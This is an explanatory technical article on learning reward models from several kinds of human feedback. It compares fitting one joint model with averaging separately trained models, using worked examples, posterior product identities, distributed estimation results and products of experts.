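# Pooling evidence versus averaging separately trained models of human preferences

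## Two ways to learn from several kinds of feedback

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their feedback. People may compare two chatbot answers, rate an answer out of five, show a robot how to do a task, or press its stop button. Feedback may also come from different groups, such as doctors and patients. A developer with several such bodies of data, or feedback sources, has two broad options, which are to fit a single model to all the data or to fit a separate model to each source and combine their outputs, most simply by averaging. The two approaches can give very different results, even when every model fits its own data perfectly.

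### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

The models here are reward models, which are fitted functions that score a piece of text or behaviour to estimate how much people want it. Developers then train another system to produce things that score highly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training a language model, includes such a stage. The language model writes responses to prompts from a public dataset, an existing open reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody labels anything new at this stage. The recipe applies a length penalty but otherwise uses the scores unchanged, so errors in them can pass directly into the language model.

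Most reward models for language learn from comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. One reason for using this format, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Getting from picks to scores takes an assumption about how people's choices depend on reward. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r, and adding a parameter for how reliable the person is, turns this into

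P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

The number β is the consistency parameter. When β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the item with the higher reward. With β = 1, the person picks that item 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3.

Lambert derives the training procedure from this formula in *Lecture 2* of a course on learning from human feedback. The reward model scores both answers, the formula turns the two scores into a probability for the choice the person made, and the training loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so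 adding 10 to every score would not change the loss. A reward model trained on comparisons therefore has no natural zero. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation, not a law of nature.

### Ratings, demonstrations and stops

Other kinds of feedback need their own assumptions. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a common form for them. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward). In a comparison, the options are the two items shown, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. In a demonstration, the options are everything the person could have done. When a person can stop a robot, the options are pressing the stop button or letting the robot carry on, and pressing it is evidence that staying put was better than what the robot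 was about to do. In the last two cases the person never sees a list of options, so the modeller has to guess it, and a wrong guess can make the reward estimate worse.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate formula for each kind of feedback. For ratings, it assumes that a rater has a noisy impression of an item's reward and a set of cutpoints that divide the scale. On a three-point scale with cutpoints at −1 and 1, for example, an item with reward 0.5 gets the lowest mark with probability 18%, the middle mark with 44% and the top mark with 38%. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, since people rarely use a scale evenly. For demonstrations, an action is exponentially more likely the more reward it lets the person collect from then on. For stops, the chance that the supervisor steps in at a given moment rises as the robot's actions fall further short, in total, of the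 best ones available, so a late stop is evidence that the early steps were tolerable.

Each kind of feedback adds something that comparisons lack. A rating applies to a single item. A stop marks behaviour as unacceptable, though it doesn't show what would have been better. A demonstration gives more information than a single comparison or stop. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, explain this difference geometrically, assuming that rewards are weighted sums of features and that people never make mistakes. One comparison or stop makes a single flat cut through the space of possible weights and rules out everything on one side. One demonstration makes many cuts, because the behaviour shown has to be at least as good as every alternative.

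### Joint and separate models

All of these formulas are likelihoods. For each possible reward function, a likelihood gives the probability of the observed feedback under a model, which measures how well that reward function accounts for the feedback. Bayesian statistics multiplies the likelihood by a prior, the probability distribution over reward functions before any feedback, and rescales the product so that it totals 1. The result is the posterior, the distribution over reward functions after seeing the feedback.

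With several sources there is a likelihood for each, and a joint model multiplies them all:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood of source 1 × likelihood of source 2 × …

Multiplying is valid if the sources are conditionally independent given the true reward, meaning that someone who already knew the reward could not use one source's data to help predict another's. The sources should still agree with each other, since they are evidence about the same reward, but the condition rules out any other link between them. If the same tired rater supplied both the comparisons and the ratings, mistakes in one would tend to accompany mistakes in the other, and the product would count the same mistake twice.

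In practice, a joint model is one reward function fitted to all the data together. Baur and colleagues use a single neural network for the reward, with a likelihood for each kind of feedback. The likelihoods, and in particular the consistency parameter given to each source, determine how many comparisons a demonstration is worth, so nobody has to choose a number such as 25 by hand.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) instead trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of simulated feedback. To score a piece of behaviour, they took the mean of the six models' scores. In a second version, they gave less weight to models that were less certain about an item. They call this "joint modeling", although each model is fitted to only one kind of feedback. The procedure is generally called score averaging. It differs from using an ensemble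 of models all trained on the same data, which measures how much a model's scores depend on chance in training.

One advantage of separate models is that a wrong assumption about one source of feedback cannot distort the model of another. An example small enough to work by hand shows their disadvantage.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot's answers differ in two features, the amount of relevant information and length, both measured relative to a bare reply with features (0, 0). The reward is w₁ × information + w₂ × length. The true weights are (3, −1), so people like information and dislike length. The modeller does not know the weights and starts with an independent normal prior for each, with mean 0 and variance 1 (N(0,1)). Everyone who gives feedback has β = 1.

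Source A is a very large set of comparisons between the bare reply and a fuller one with features (1, 1), so the extra information always comes with an equal amount of extra length. The fuller reply has a true reward of 3 − 1 = 2, so people choose it 88% of the time. From that 88%, the modeller can infer only that w₁ + w₂ = 2. The weights could be (2, 0), (3, −1) or (10, −8), and more comparisons of the same sort would not help to distinguish them. The estimate therefore depends on the prior. An N(0,1) prior on each weight makes values near zero more probable, so the best estimate from source A is (1, 1), the point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 nearest to zero.

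In source B, all replies are equally long. People compare the bare reply with one whose features are (1, 0) and choose the informative one 95% of the time, which gives w₁ = 3. These comparisons provide no evidence about length, so the second weight stays at its prior mean of 0. The best estimate from B is (3, 0).

The average of the two guesses is (2, 0.5). Its second weight has the wrong sign, so the averaged model implies that people enjoy length for its own sake. A joint model combines both facts: w₁ is 3 and the weights sum to 2, so w₂ is −1. This gives exactly (3, −1), and the prior no longer matters because only one pair of weights fits both sources.

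Now take a long answer with little in it, with features (1, 4).

| Model | Weights | Score of (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | (3, −1) | −1 |
| Source A alone | (1, 1) | 5 |
| Source B alone | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Average of A and B | (2, 0.5) | 4 |
| Joint model | (3, −1) | −1 |

People prefer the bare reply, which scores 0, to the padded one, whose true score is −1. The averaged model scores the padded reply well above the bare one, so a chatbot trained against it would learn to pad. Changing the weights in the average does not help, because any weighted average of 5 and 3 lies between 3 and 5.

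Checking each model against its own data would not have exposed the problem, because A's guess of (1, 1) predicts the 88% in A's comparisons exactly, and B's guess predicts B's 95%. Each model is wrong only about answers unlike those in its own data, where its predictions depend on the prior. The averaged model fits neither set of data, predicting 92% for A's comparisons and 88% for B's.

### What a source can hand over

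Averaging is only one way to combine separate models, and a single score is about the least that a model can contribute. There are five things that a source might pass to whoever does the combining. For source A they look like this:

| Handed over | What it is for source A |
|---|---|
| Raw data | The comparisons: people chose (1, 1) over (0, 0) 88% of the time |
| Full posterior | All pairs of weights that sum to 2, with (1, 1) the most probable |
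| Fitted parameters | The weights (1, 1) |
| Prediction for an item | The score of (1, 4) is about 5, with a standard deviation of 2.1 |
| Single score | 5 |

Sharing the raw data makes it possible to fit a joint model. Another option, sharing full posteriors, is an established practice in statistics. *Combining chains of Bayesian models with Markov melding* (2021) describes a method for large models whose parts are easy to fit separately but take too much computation to fit in one step. The method fits the parts first, then combines samples from their posteriors or, more roughly, normal distributions that summarise those posteriors.

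A posterior over two weights contains more information than a separate distribution for each weight. A's marginal for each weight, meaning the distribution of that weight alone, ignoring its dependence on the other, is normal with mean 1 and variance ½. Someone who received only these two marginals could not tell that the weights have to sum to 2.

Fitted parameters leave out more information, including how uncertain they are. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* contrasts Bayesian inference, which measures uncertainty, with maximum likelihood, which returns only the parameter values that make the observed preferences most probable. Reward models for language usually use maximum likelihood. A's weights are enough to score any answer, but they don't show whether the data or the prior determined the values (1, 1).

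B predicts a score of 3 for the padded answer with a standard deviation of 4, a sign that B's data hardly bear on that answer. Metz and colleagues' second version of averaging takes standard deviations into account. But if we weight each score here in inverse proportion to its standard deviation, A's 5 gets nearly twice the weight of B's 3, and the average rises from 4 to 4.3, further from the truth. Both models were uncertain, yet the true score could have been found from the two data sets together. What did the average discard, and could a better way of combining the two models have kept it?

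## What separate models must pass on for nothing to be lost

Separate models can reproduce the joint model exactly if each one passes on its whole posterior. The person combining them multiplies the posteriors and divides out the extra copies of the prior. In the example of the padded chatbot answer, source A's posterior covers only pairs of weights that sum to 2, and source B's covers only pairs with w₁ = 3. Their product is zero everywhere except at (3, −1), the true weights. Averaging the two best guesses discarded the shapes of the posteriors, which were needed to find these weights.

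### The product identity

Suppose there are M sources, each with its own model, and every model starts from the same prior. For each source k, Bayes' rule gives

posterior k ∝ prior × likelihood k

Multiplying all M posteriors together brings in M copies of the prior:

posterior 1 × … × posterior M ∝ prior^M × likelihood 1 × … × likelihood M

The joint posterior has the same likelihoods but only one copy of the prior. Dividing by the other M − 1 copies therefore gives

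joint posterior ∝ (posterior 1 × … × posterior M) / prior^(M−1)

Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*. They call the combined distribution the "oracle posterior" because it matches the posterior of someone who had seen all the data. The sources could equally well pass on their likelihoods, since dividing a posterior by the prior gives the likelihood back.

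Statisticians mostly use the identity to save computing time. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard way to draw random samples from a posterior, is slow on large datasets, so splitting the data across machines helps. Neiswanger, Wang and Xing (2013), in *Asymptotically Exact, Embarrassingly Parallel MCMC*, gave each of M machines the prior raised to the power 1/M. These fractional priors multiply to one whole prior, so there are no extra copies to divide out at the end. *Parallelizing MCMC with Machine Learning Classifier and Its Criterion* (2024) also uses fractional priors and adds that they are purely a computing device and that the analyst's real prior is still the whole one.

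An example with one unknown shows how much it matters how many times the prior is counted. Let θ be the probability that a person prefers the shorter of two replies. The modeller's prior is Beta(10, 10). A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a / (a + b), so this prior has mean 0.5 and carries about as much weight as 20 earlier comparisons that split evenly. Two groups of raters make ten comparisons each, and each group picks the shorter reply nine times. Updating the prior adds the picks for the shorter reply to a and the picks against it to b, so each group's posterior is Beta(19, 11), with mean 0.633.

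| Way of combining the two groups | Result | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the posteriors | Beta(19, 11) | 0.633 | 0.087 |
| Multiply them, without dividing by the prior | Beta(37, 21) | 0.638 | 0.063 |
| Multiply them and divide by the prior | Beta(28, 12) | 0.700 | 0.072 |
| Fit a joint model to all 20 comparisons | Beta(28, 12) | 0.700 | 0.072 |

The joint model combines 20 real comparisons with the prior's 20 imaginary ones. Each separate model combines only 10 real comparisons with the same 20 imaginary ones, and averaging the two models doesn't change that ratio. Adding more groups wouldn't change it either. If ten groups had each picked the shorter reply nine times in ten, the joint mean would be 0.833, and with a hundred groups it would be 0.892, but the average of the separate models would stay at 0.633.

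Multiplying the two posteriors without dividing by the prior counts the prior's imaginary comparisons twice. The mean stays close to 0.633, but the distribution is narrower than the joint posterior, so the result is both further from the data and more confident. Fractional priors avoid this by giving each group the square root of the prior. The square root of Beta(10, 10) is proportional to Beta(5.5, 5.5), so each group's posterior is Beta(14.5, 6.5), and their product is proportional to Beta(28, 12), the joint posterior.

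Whoever combines the models must know the prior to divide by it. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst has written the prior down. A neural network's prior is mostly implicit in its starting weights, its regularisation penalty and when training stops, so the combiner has no formula to divide by.

### What the identity assumes

Besides counting the prior once, the derivation requires all the posteriors to be about the same unknowns. They may not be, even when two models use the same word for a quantity. In source A, information and length always rise together, so a modeller might leave length out and fit only a weight for information, which would be 2. Source B gives a weight of 3 for information. Both numbers are right, but A's measures the effect of information plus the length that comes with it, so multiplying the two posteriors would produce a meaningless compromise. Medical researchers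 meet this problem when studies record different facts about their patients. *Generalized Meta-Analysis for Multiple Regression Models Across Studies with Disparate Covariate Information* (2017) mathematically relates the parameters of a smaller regression to those of a larger one, so that studies with different variables can all inform one rich model.

Some models have parameters with no fixed meaning. Matrix factorisation, for example, models a table of ratings by giving every user and item a few hidden traits. The traits come in no particular order, so the first trait on one machine may correspond to the third on another. *Distributed Bayesian Matrix Factorization with Limited Communication* (2017) describes the standard product methods as poorly suited to such models, and suggests priors strong enough to give the parameters a fixed meaning. Neural reward models have the same problem,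 because swapping two hidden units reorders the parameters without changing any score.

The identity also requires conditional independence, which fails most plainly when two sources share data. If a vendor sold the same ten comparisons to both teams in the Beta example, the right posterior would be Beta(19, 11), since only ten comparisons exist. The product rule would give Beta(28, 12), as if there were twenty. Simple averaging happens to give the right posterior in this case.

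Koliander and colleagues work out the cases in between for normally distributed observations, some private to one source and some common to all. The combiner raises each posterior to a power and adjusts the power of the prior to match. For two sources with r private observations each and s shared ones, their formula gives a power of (r + s) / (r + 2s). This is 1 when the sources share nothing, as in the product rule, and approaches ½ when they share nearly everything, which amounts to a geometric average of the two posteriors. Powers can also be negative. If three sources share four observations and have one, four and four private ones, the source with one private observation gets a power of −1/7. Together, the three posteriors count the shared observations three times, and the negative power partly offsets this.

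These powers prevent double counting, but they cannot recover all the information. Suppose two sources each have five private observations and share another five. There are 15 distinct observations, but the best possible combination of the two posteriors is only as informative as 13.3. This is because each source passes on a mean over ten observations, and the combiner cannot tell how much of that mean came from the shared half. The combiner also has to know how large the overlap is. If sources depend on each other without having any records in common, for instance because both groups of raters worked from the same misleading instructions, the combiner has to guess the size of the overlap.

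If a source's likelihood is wrong, the algebra still holds, so the product reproduces the joint model's mistakes. A later section covers these mistakes.

The last condition is that the sources pass on full posteriors. Suppose the combiner in the chatbot example received only the marginals for each weight. B's data contain no information about length, so B's marginal for w₂ is just the prior. After dividing by the prior, only A's marginal remains for w₂, with mean 1. The combined weights are (3, 1), which score the padded answer at 7, while the true score is −1. The plain average gave 4, so the correct rule did worse than the crude one when it had only the marginals.

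Approximate posteriors carry a similar risk. In a thousand random draws from A's posterior, only about two would have a w₁ of 3 or more, so few of A's samples would fall near the true weights. *Parallel MCMC Without Embarrassing Failures* (2022) describes how samplers often miss some of the peaks when a posterior has several, and may under-represent regions of low density. A region missing from one posterior is also missing from the product, however strongly the other sources' data support it.

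A normal approximation to a posterior over k parameters needs about k²/2 variances and covariances. That is only a few numbers for two weights, but a reward model with a billion parameters would need roughly 5 × 10¹⁷, far more than the feedback itself would take up.

### Sufficient statistics

In the Beta example, a group can send two counts, nine picks for the shorter reply and one against, instead of a whole curve. The combiner adds them to the other group's counts. The counts leave out only the order of the picks, which does not affect the posterior. A summary that gives the same posterior as the full data is called a sufficient statistic.

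The posterior mean alone is not enough. A group that picked the shorter reply 28 times in 40 would also have a mean of 0.633, since (10 + 28) / (20 + 40) = 38/60. If two groups both report 0.633, the joint answer is 0.70 if each made ten comparisons and 0.66 if each made forty. Sending the standard deviation with the mean would be enough here, because the two determine a Beta distribution.

Koliander and colleagues show that adding up summaries works for every exponential family. This is a large class of models, including the normal distribution and coin flips, whose likelihood has the form

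exp(η(θ) · t − A(θ))

up to a factor that does not involve θ. Here t is a statistic of fixed length, however much data there is, and η and A are known functions. With conditionally independent sources, the combiner adds the t's and adds the A's.

The Bradley-Terry model fits this form when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the consistency parameter is known. For each comparison, let d be the first item's features minus the second's. Then t is the sum of d over the comparisons that the first item won, and A(w) is the sum of log(1 + exp(w · d)) over all the comparisons. The function A depends on which pairs people saw, not on what they chose, so a source has to pass on both t and a description of its pairs. This description is short for source A, where every pair differs by (1, 1), but it is a long list for a source with varied pairs.

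Neural reward models generally have no sufficient statistic much smaller than the data itself. Developers usually have a set of fitted parameters instead, so it matters how much information those parameters lose.

### Combining fitted models

Liu and Ihler (2014), in *Distributed Estimation, Information Loss and Exponential Families*, studied data divided into d equal groups, with a model fitted to each by maximum likelihood, and compared two ways to combine the fits. Linear averaging takes the mean of the parameters. KL averaging finds the single model closest to all d fitted models at once, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. This amounts to simulating a very large dataset from each fitted model, all of the same size, and then fitting one model to all the simulated data.

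Their example is a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown variance. Suppose two equal groups of data have variances of 1 and 9. A joint fit gives a variance of 5, and so does averaging the two variances. But averaging the standard deviations, 1 and 3, gives 2, which is a variance of 4. Averaging the precisions (one over the variance), 1 and 1/9, gives 5/9, which is a variance of 1.8. The fitted models are the same in all three cases, but the results differ because the average depends on which parameter is used to describe the model. KL averaging gives 5 whichever parameter is used.

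Liu and Ihler prove that KL averaging recovers the joint fit exactly for any full exponential family, meaning one whose natural parameters η can take every value for which the formula is defined. A maximum-likelihood fit in such a family reproduces the average of the sufficient statistic in its own data. Data simulated from each fit have the same average as the real data used for that fit, so the combined simulated data match the combined real data in this average, which is all the joint fit depends on.

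Outside these families, some loss is unavoidable. In a curved exponential family, the natural parameters must stay on a curve or a curved surface. Liu and Ihler use the example of a two-dimensional normal distribution whose mean must lie on an ellipse. The data's average can fall anywhere in the plane, but the fitted model records only a position along the ellipse. The fit leaves out how far that average was from the ellipse, which would have helped in combining one group with another.

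The size of the loss depends on the statistical curvature γ, which Bradley Efron defined in 1975. For a model with one parameter, γ measures how sharply the family bends at the true value. Replacing a dataset with its maximum-likelihood fit loses information worth about γ² observations. A joint fit loses this once and d separate fits lose it d times, so fitting separately loses about (d − 1)γ² more observations' worth of information. Liu and Ihler prove that, in large samples, no way of combining the d fits can reduce this extra loss. KL averaging achieves this bound, but linear averaging in general does not, and it makes errors even in full exponential families.

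The bound can vary widely within the same model. For an ellipse with semi-axes of 1 and 5, and data split ten ways, the formula gives a loss of a tenth of one observation at the point Liu and Ihler chose for their simulations. At the sharp end of the ellipse, γ is 5 and the loss is 9 × 25 = 225 observations. Neither loss grows with the dataset, so both become negligible with enough data. The cutpoint model for ratings is curved in this sense, but the Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards and known consistency is not.

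### Averaging fitted parameters

Linear averaging is still the common choice because it is simple, and with plenty of data it can be nearly as good as a joint fit. Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, bounded its mean squared error for N observations divided among m machines. One part of the error shrinks like 1/N, as in a joint fit, and the other shrinks like (m/N)². The first part dominates as long as m is below √N, which is a thousand machines for a million observations.

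Rosenblatt and Nadler (2015), in *On the Optimality of Averaging in Distributed Statistical Learning*, extended the analysis to a wider range of methods and derived the error itself rather than a bound on it. If the number of parameters stays fixed while the data on each machine grow, the ratio of the averaged fit's error to the joint fit's error tends to 1, and the two errors differ only in the next, smaller term. Averaging tends to cancel the random errors in the separate fits, but not a bias they all share. This bias is roughly proportional to one over the number of observations, and each machine has only N/m of them, so the average has about m times the bias of the joint fit.

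For ordinary linear regression this bias is zero, and averaging loses very little accuracy. Rosenblatt and Nadler calculate that with a million observations and 100 parameters, one could use up to 991 machines before the error exceeded the joint fit's by 10%. Each machine would then have about ten observations per parameter. In their simulations, non-linear models lost considerably more accuracy when the machines had little data. One of those models was logistic regression, which is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model when rewards are linear.

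Averaging separate Bradley-Terry fits can fail badly when the groups are small. Suppose people prefer the shorter reply 90% of the time, and each group makes ten comparisons. In 35% of groups the choice will be unanimous, which makes the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward difference infinite. The average over a hundred such groups is then almost certainly infinite too, whereas a joint fit to the same thousand comparisons gives about 2.2, which is correct. A regularisation penalty keeps the separate estimates finite, but it also pulls them all towards zero.

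That pull is the same problem as in the Beta example, since a fixed penalty acts like a prior and each separate fit applies it in full to a fraction of the data. Rosenblatt and Nadler point out that this occasionally helps. If the true parameters are zero, the extra shrinkage moves the estimates in the right direction, and the averaged fit is more accurate than the joint one.

Zhang and his co-authors suggest a correction for the bias. Each machine also fits its model to a random subsample of its own data. The subsample estimate is more biased than the full one, and comparing the two shows roughly how large the bias is, so the machine can subtract it. This reduces the second part of the error from (m/N)² to (m/N)³. They tested the correction on 240 million records from a Chinese search engine, using a model with 740,000 variables to predict which advertisements people would click, and report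 a substantial improvement over plain averaging.

All of this supposes many observations per parameter. Rosenblatt and Nadler also analysed linear models in which the number of parameters p grows in proportion to the number of observations n on each machine. Averaging then loses accuracy in the leading term, and more data in the same proportion do not remove the loss. For least squares their formulas imply that averaging multiplies the mean squared error by

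(1 − κ/m) / (1 − κ), where κ = p/n

With ten machines and five observations per parameter, the averaged model's error is about 23% higher than a joint fit's. With two observations per parameter, it is 90% higher. Below one observation per parameter the formula no longer applies, and Rosenblatt and Nadler cite work by Shamir and others showing that averaging can be arbitrarily worse than a joint fit. Reward models built on large language models have billions of parameters and usually far fewer comparisons, so these guarantees don't cover them.

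### Feedback sources are not random splits

A more basic reason for caution about these results is that Zhang and colleagues and Rosenblatt and Nadler both assume the data were divided among machines at random. Every machine then gets the same mixture of cases, and the separate fits differ only by chance. Feedback from different sources is not divided this way. Comparisons and demonstrations are different kinds of data, and doctors and patients may ask a chatbot about different things. Rosenblatt and Nadler say the assumption may be "overly restrictive" and leave systematic differences between machines to future research.

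In the chatbot example, averaging would have worked if someone had shuffled the comparisons from A and B together before dividing them between two models. Both models would then have trained on replies of equal length as well as replies whose length rose with their information. Each would have learned weights close to (3, −1), so their average would have been close to (3, −1) too. The actual split breaks a condition in the theory. Zhang and colleagues note that logistic regression meets their requirements as long as the features' covariance matrix has full rank, which means that no feature is completely predictable from the others. In source A, length is completely predictable from information, and in source B it never varies.

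Liu and Ihler tested an uneven split on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Their model was a Gaussian mixture, which describes the images as coming from ten overlapping, normally distributed clusters. They divided the training images into ten groups, first at random and then by digit, with the zeros in one group, the ones in another, and so on. They judged each combined model by the probability it gave to the training images and to separate test images.

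With the random split, KL averaging did about as well as a joint fit, even with little data. Linear averaging did badly at every sample size, partly because the clusters have no fixed order, so it averaged unrelated ones together. Matching similar clusters before averaging fixed this once there was enough data. With the split by digit, KL averaging still did as well as the joint fit. Linear averaging did much worse even with large samples, and matching no longer fixed this, since a model of zeros and a model of sevens have no corresponding clusters to match.

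Liu and Ihler found a similar failure when the model was wrong. They generated data whose true mean lay off the ellipse, so that two opposite points on the ellipse both fitted fairly well. Some groups' fits landed near one point and some near the other. KL averaging gave one of the two points, as a joint fit does. The linear average fell between them and fitted the data poorly.

KL averaging can handle data split by digit because each fitted model can generate images, and the model trained on zeros generates only zeros. A reward model, however, scores any pair of answers, even if its training data contained no evidence about them.

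In the chatbot example, suppose each model labels only the pairs that its own source compared. Both models are accurate on those pairs, so a new model fitted to their predictions gets the correct weights, (3, −1). Now suppose both models label both sets of pairs. B's data contain no evidence about length, but B's model still makes predictions for A's pairs, and A's model makes poor predictions for B's. Fitting one model to the averaged predictions gives weights of about (1.7, 0.7), so people again appear to like length. The separate models have the same parameters in both cases, so the combiner also needs a record of which pairs each source compared. Fitting one model to each source's predictions on its own pairs reproduces the joint maximum-likelihood fit for any Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards and known consistency, because each separate fit reproduces the statistic t on its own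 pairs.

Medical statisticians have long worked with data from separate sources that were not created by a random split. When they have the original records from several trials, they can analyse all the records in one model or analyse each trial separately and combine the results. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2023), in *Two-stage or not two-stage?*, call these the one-stage and two-stage approaches. In the two-stage approach, each trial contributes an estimate of the treatment's effect and a standard error. Lin and Zeng (2010), in *On the relative efficiency of using summary statistics versus individual-level data*, found that when the trials share the effect of interest, using the original records instead of these summaries brings no gain in efficiency in large samples for all the commonly used parametric and semiparametric models.

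This is encouraging for separate models, but a trial normally estimates the treatment effect on its own. Source A cannot estimate either of its weights without help from the prior. The standard error of each weight is then infinite, and a combiner who weighted estimates by their standard errors would ignore A entirely. The remedy is to pass on a matrix H, the Fisher information, which records how strongly the data bear on every combination of weights. The combined estimate is

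w = (H₁ + … + H_M)⁻¹ (H₁w₁ + … + H_M w_M)

For source A, H is a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), so the data bear only on the sum of the weights. For source B, H is a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Putting these matrices into the formula with A's fitted weights (1, 1) and B's fitted weights (3, 0) gives (3, −1), however many comparisons each source made. Here it is enough for each source to pass on its two fitted weights and its two-by-two matrix.

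Replacing the mean with a median does not solve this problem. Minsker and Strawn (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation*, point out that one corrupted fit can spoil an average, whereas a median stays stable as long as at least half the fits are sound. Their results allow groups of different sizes and data that follow different distributions, but they require each estimate to centre on the true value as its data grow. A's estimate of (1, 1) does not do this however much data A has.

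For a large neural reward model, H is as impractically large as the covariance matrix of a full posterior. Labelling each source's own pairs is still feasible if the developer has those pairs. Someone who has downloaded a reward model often does not have them and can only use the model to score new items.

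## Multiplying predictions: products of experts and Bayesian committee machines

Someone who has several reward models but not their training data can still combine the models' predictions on new items. Two families of methods do this by multiplication. A product of experts multiplies the probabilities that the models give to an item, while a Bayesian committee machine multiplies their probability distributions over the item's unknown score. Both can keep information that averaging the scores loses, but how much depends on how the models were trained and what each one outputs besides a score.

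### Products and mixtures

The models in a product of experts are the "experts", and all of them assign probabilities to the same kind of item, such as a reply or an image. The product gives item d the probability

p(d) = f₁(d) × … × f_M(d) / Z

Here f₁(d) is the probability of d under the first expert, and Z is the sum of the same product over every possible item. Dividing by Z (renormalising) makes the probabilities sum to 1. A mixture instead takes a weighted mean of the experts' probabilities.

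Suppose 90% of the replies people like are accurate and 90% are short, and the two properties are unrelated. One expert models only accuracy and treats short and long replies as equally likely. The other models only length.

| Reply | Accuracy expert | Length expert | Equal mixture | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, short | 45% | 45% | 45% | 81% |
| Accurate, long | 45% | 5% | 25% | 9% |
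| Inaccurate, short | 5% | 45% | 25% | 9% |
| Inaccurate, long | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1% |

The product matches the true proportions, while the mixture gives far too much probability to replies with only one of the two properties. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, explains that an expert in a product can waste much of its probability on unsuitable items, as long as the other experts waste theirs on different ones. In a model of sentences, one expert could enforce subject-verb agreement and another tense agreement. A mixture can never be sharper than its components, so each component would have to cover all the rules of grammar alone.

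Averaging scores is a form of multiplying predictions. If each model gives a reply a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, multiplying the probabilities adds the scores, and raising each of the M experts' probabilities to the power 1/M before multiplying averages them. Multiplication cannot help when both experts are wrong about the same item. In the running example, source A's model scores the padded answer at 5 and source B's scores it at 3, while both score the bare reply at 0. The padded answer's scores add to 8 and average to 4, so both rules prefer it, although its true score is −1.

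### Training the experts together

Statisticians were multiplying probabilities before Hinton, under the name logarithmic opinion pool, but they had mostly looked for the best weights for experts that had been trained or programmed separately. Hinton's method trains the experts together. An earlier, shorter paper, *Modelling High-Dimensional Data by Combining Simple Experts* (2000), suggests that others may have avoided this because fitting a product to data looked difficult.

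The difficulty comes from Z, which depends on every expert. To make an observed item d more probable, one adjusts expert m's parameters θ along the gradient

gradient of log f_m(d) − average gradient of log f_m(c), over items c drawn from the whole product

The first term involves only expert m. The second is an average over items the combined model produces, and it lowers expert m's probability for items that appear too often. If another expert already makes an item improbable, the item rarely appears in this average, so training does little to lower expert m's probability for it. Each expert's training therefore depends on which items the others already make improbable.

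Computing the average exactly would require drawing items from the whole product. The usual method is Gibbs sampling, which alternates between drawing values for the experts' hidden variables and drawing a new item from those values. It takes many rounds to settle, and the samples vary so much that the noise obscures the gradient. Hinton starts from a real item and stops after one round, which yields a slightly altered copy, or reconstruction. Training then raises each expert's log probability for the real item and lowers it for the reconstruction, so the model learns not to distort the data.

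This procedure approximately minimises contrastive divergence, which is the KL divergence from the data to the model's distribution minus the KL divergence from the reconstructions to the model's distribution. The average over the whole product appears in both divergences and cancels. Hinton ignores a remaining term, which arises because changing the parameters also changes the reconstructions. He checked this shortcut on 1,000 networks small enough for exact calculation, and one update made the data less likely in only two of them.

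Experts trained together can specialise in ways that would make them useless alone. In one of Hinton's examples, an expert for sentences gives extra probability to any string in which "up" appears somewhere after "shut", and treats all other strings nearly alike. This expert is a terrible model of English by itself, but in a product it captures a long-range pattern that a single model of the same type would lack the spare memory to represent.

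Training the experts together also prevents double counting. Suppose that 90% of replies are short and that two experts both model length. Trained separately, each gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a short reply, and their product gives 81 to 1. Trained together, each might give 3 to 1, so that their product gives the correct 9 to 1. Raising each separately trained expert to the power ½ would have the same effect. But applying that power to the accuracy and length experts in the table would cut the probability of an accurate, short reply from the correct 81% to 56%. The right power depends on how much the experts overlap, which cannot be determined from one expert's training data alone.

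In Hinton's simulations, training the experts separately before training them together made the product much more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. Starting all the experts from vague, random distributions worked better.

### Products of experts in reward models

Training reward models together is much easier than training Hinton's models of images. A comparison has only two possible items, so Z has two terms and contrastive divergence is unnecessary. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a product of experts to stop a reward model from favouring long answers. They trained a large main expert and a smaller "bias-only" expert together on the same comparisons. They added noise to the smaller expert's input, which obscures a text's meaning but leaves its length visible. When the bias expert already accounts for a choice, training pushes the main expert less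 towards rewarding length. The researchers then discarded the bias expert and trained a language model against the main one.

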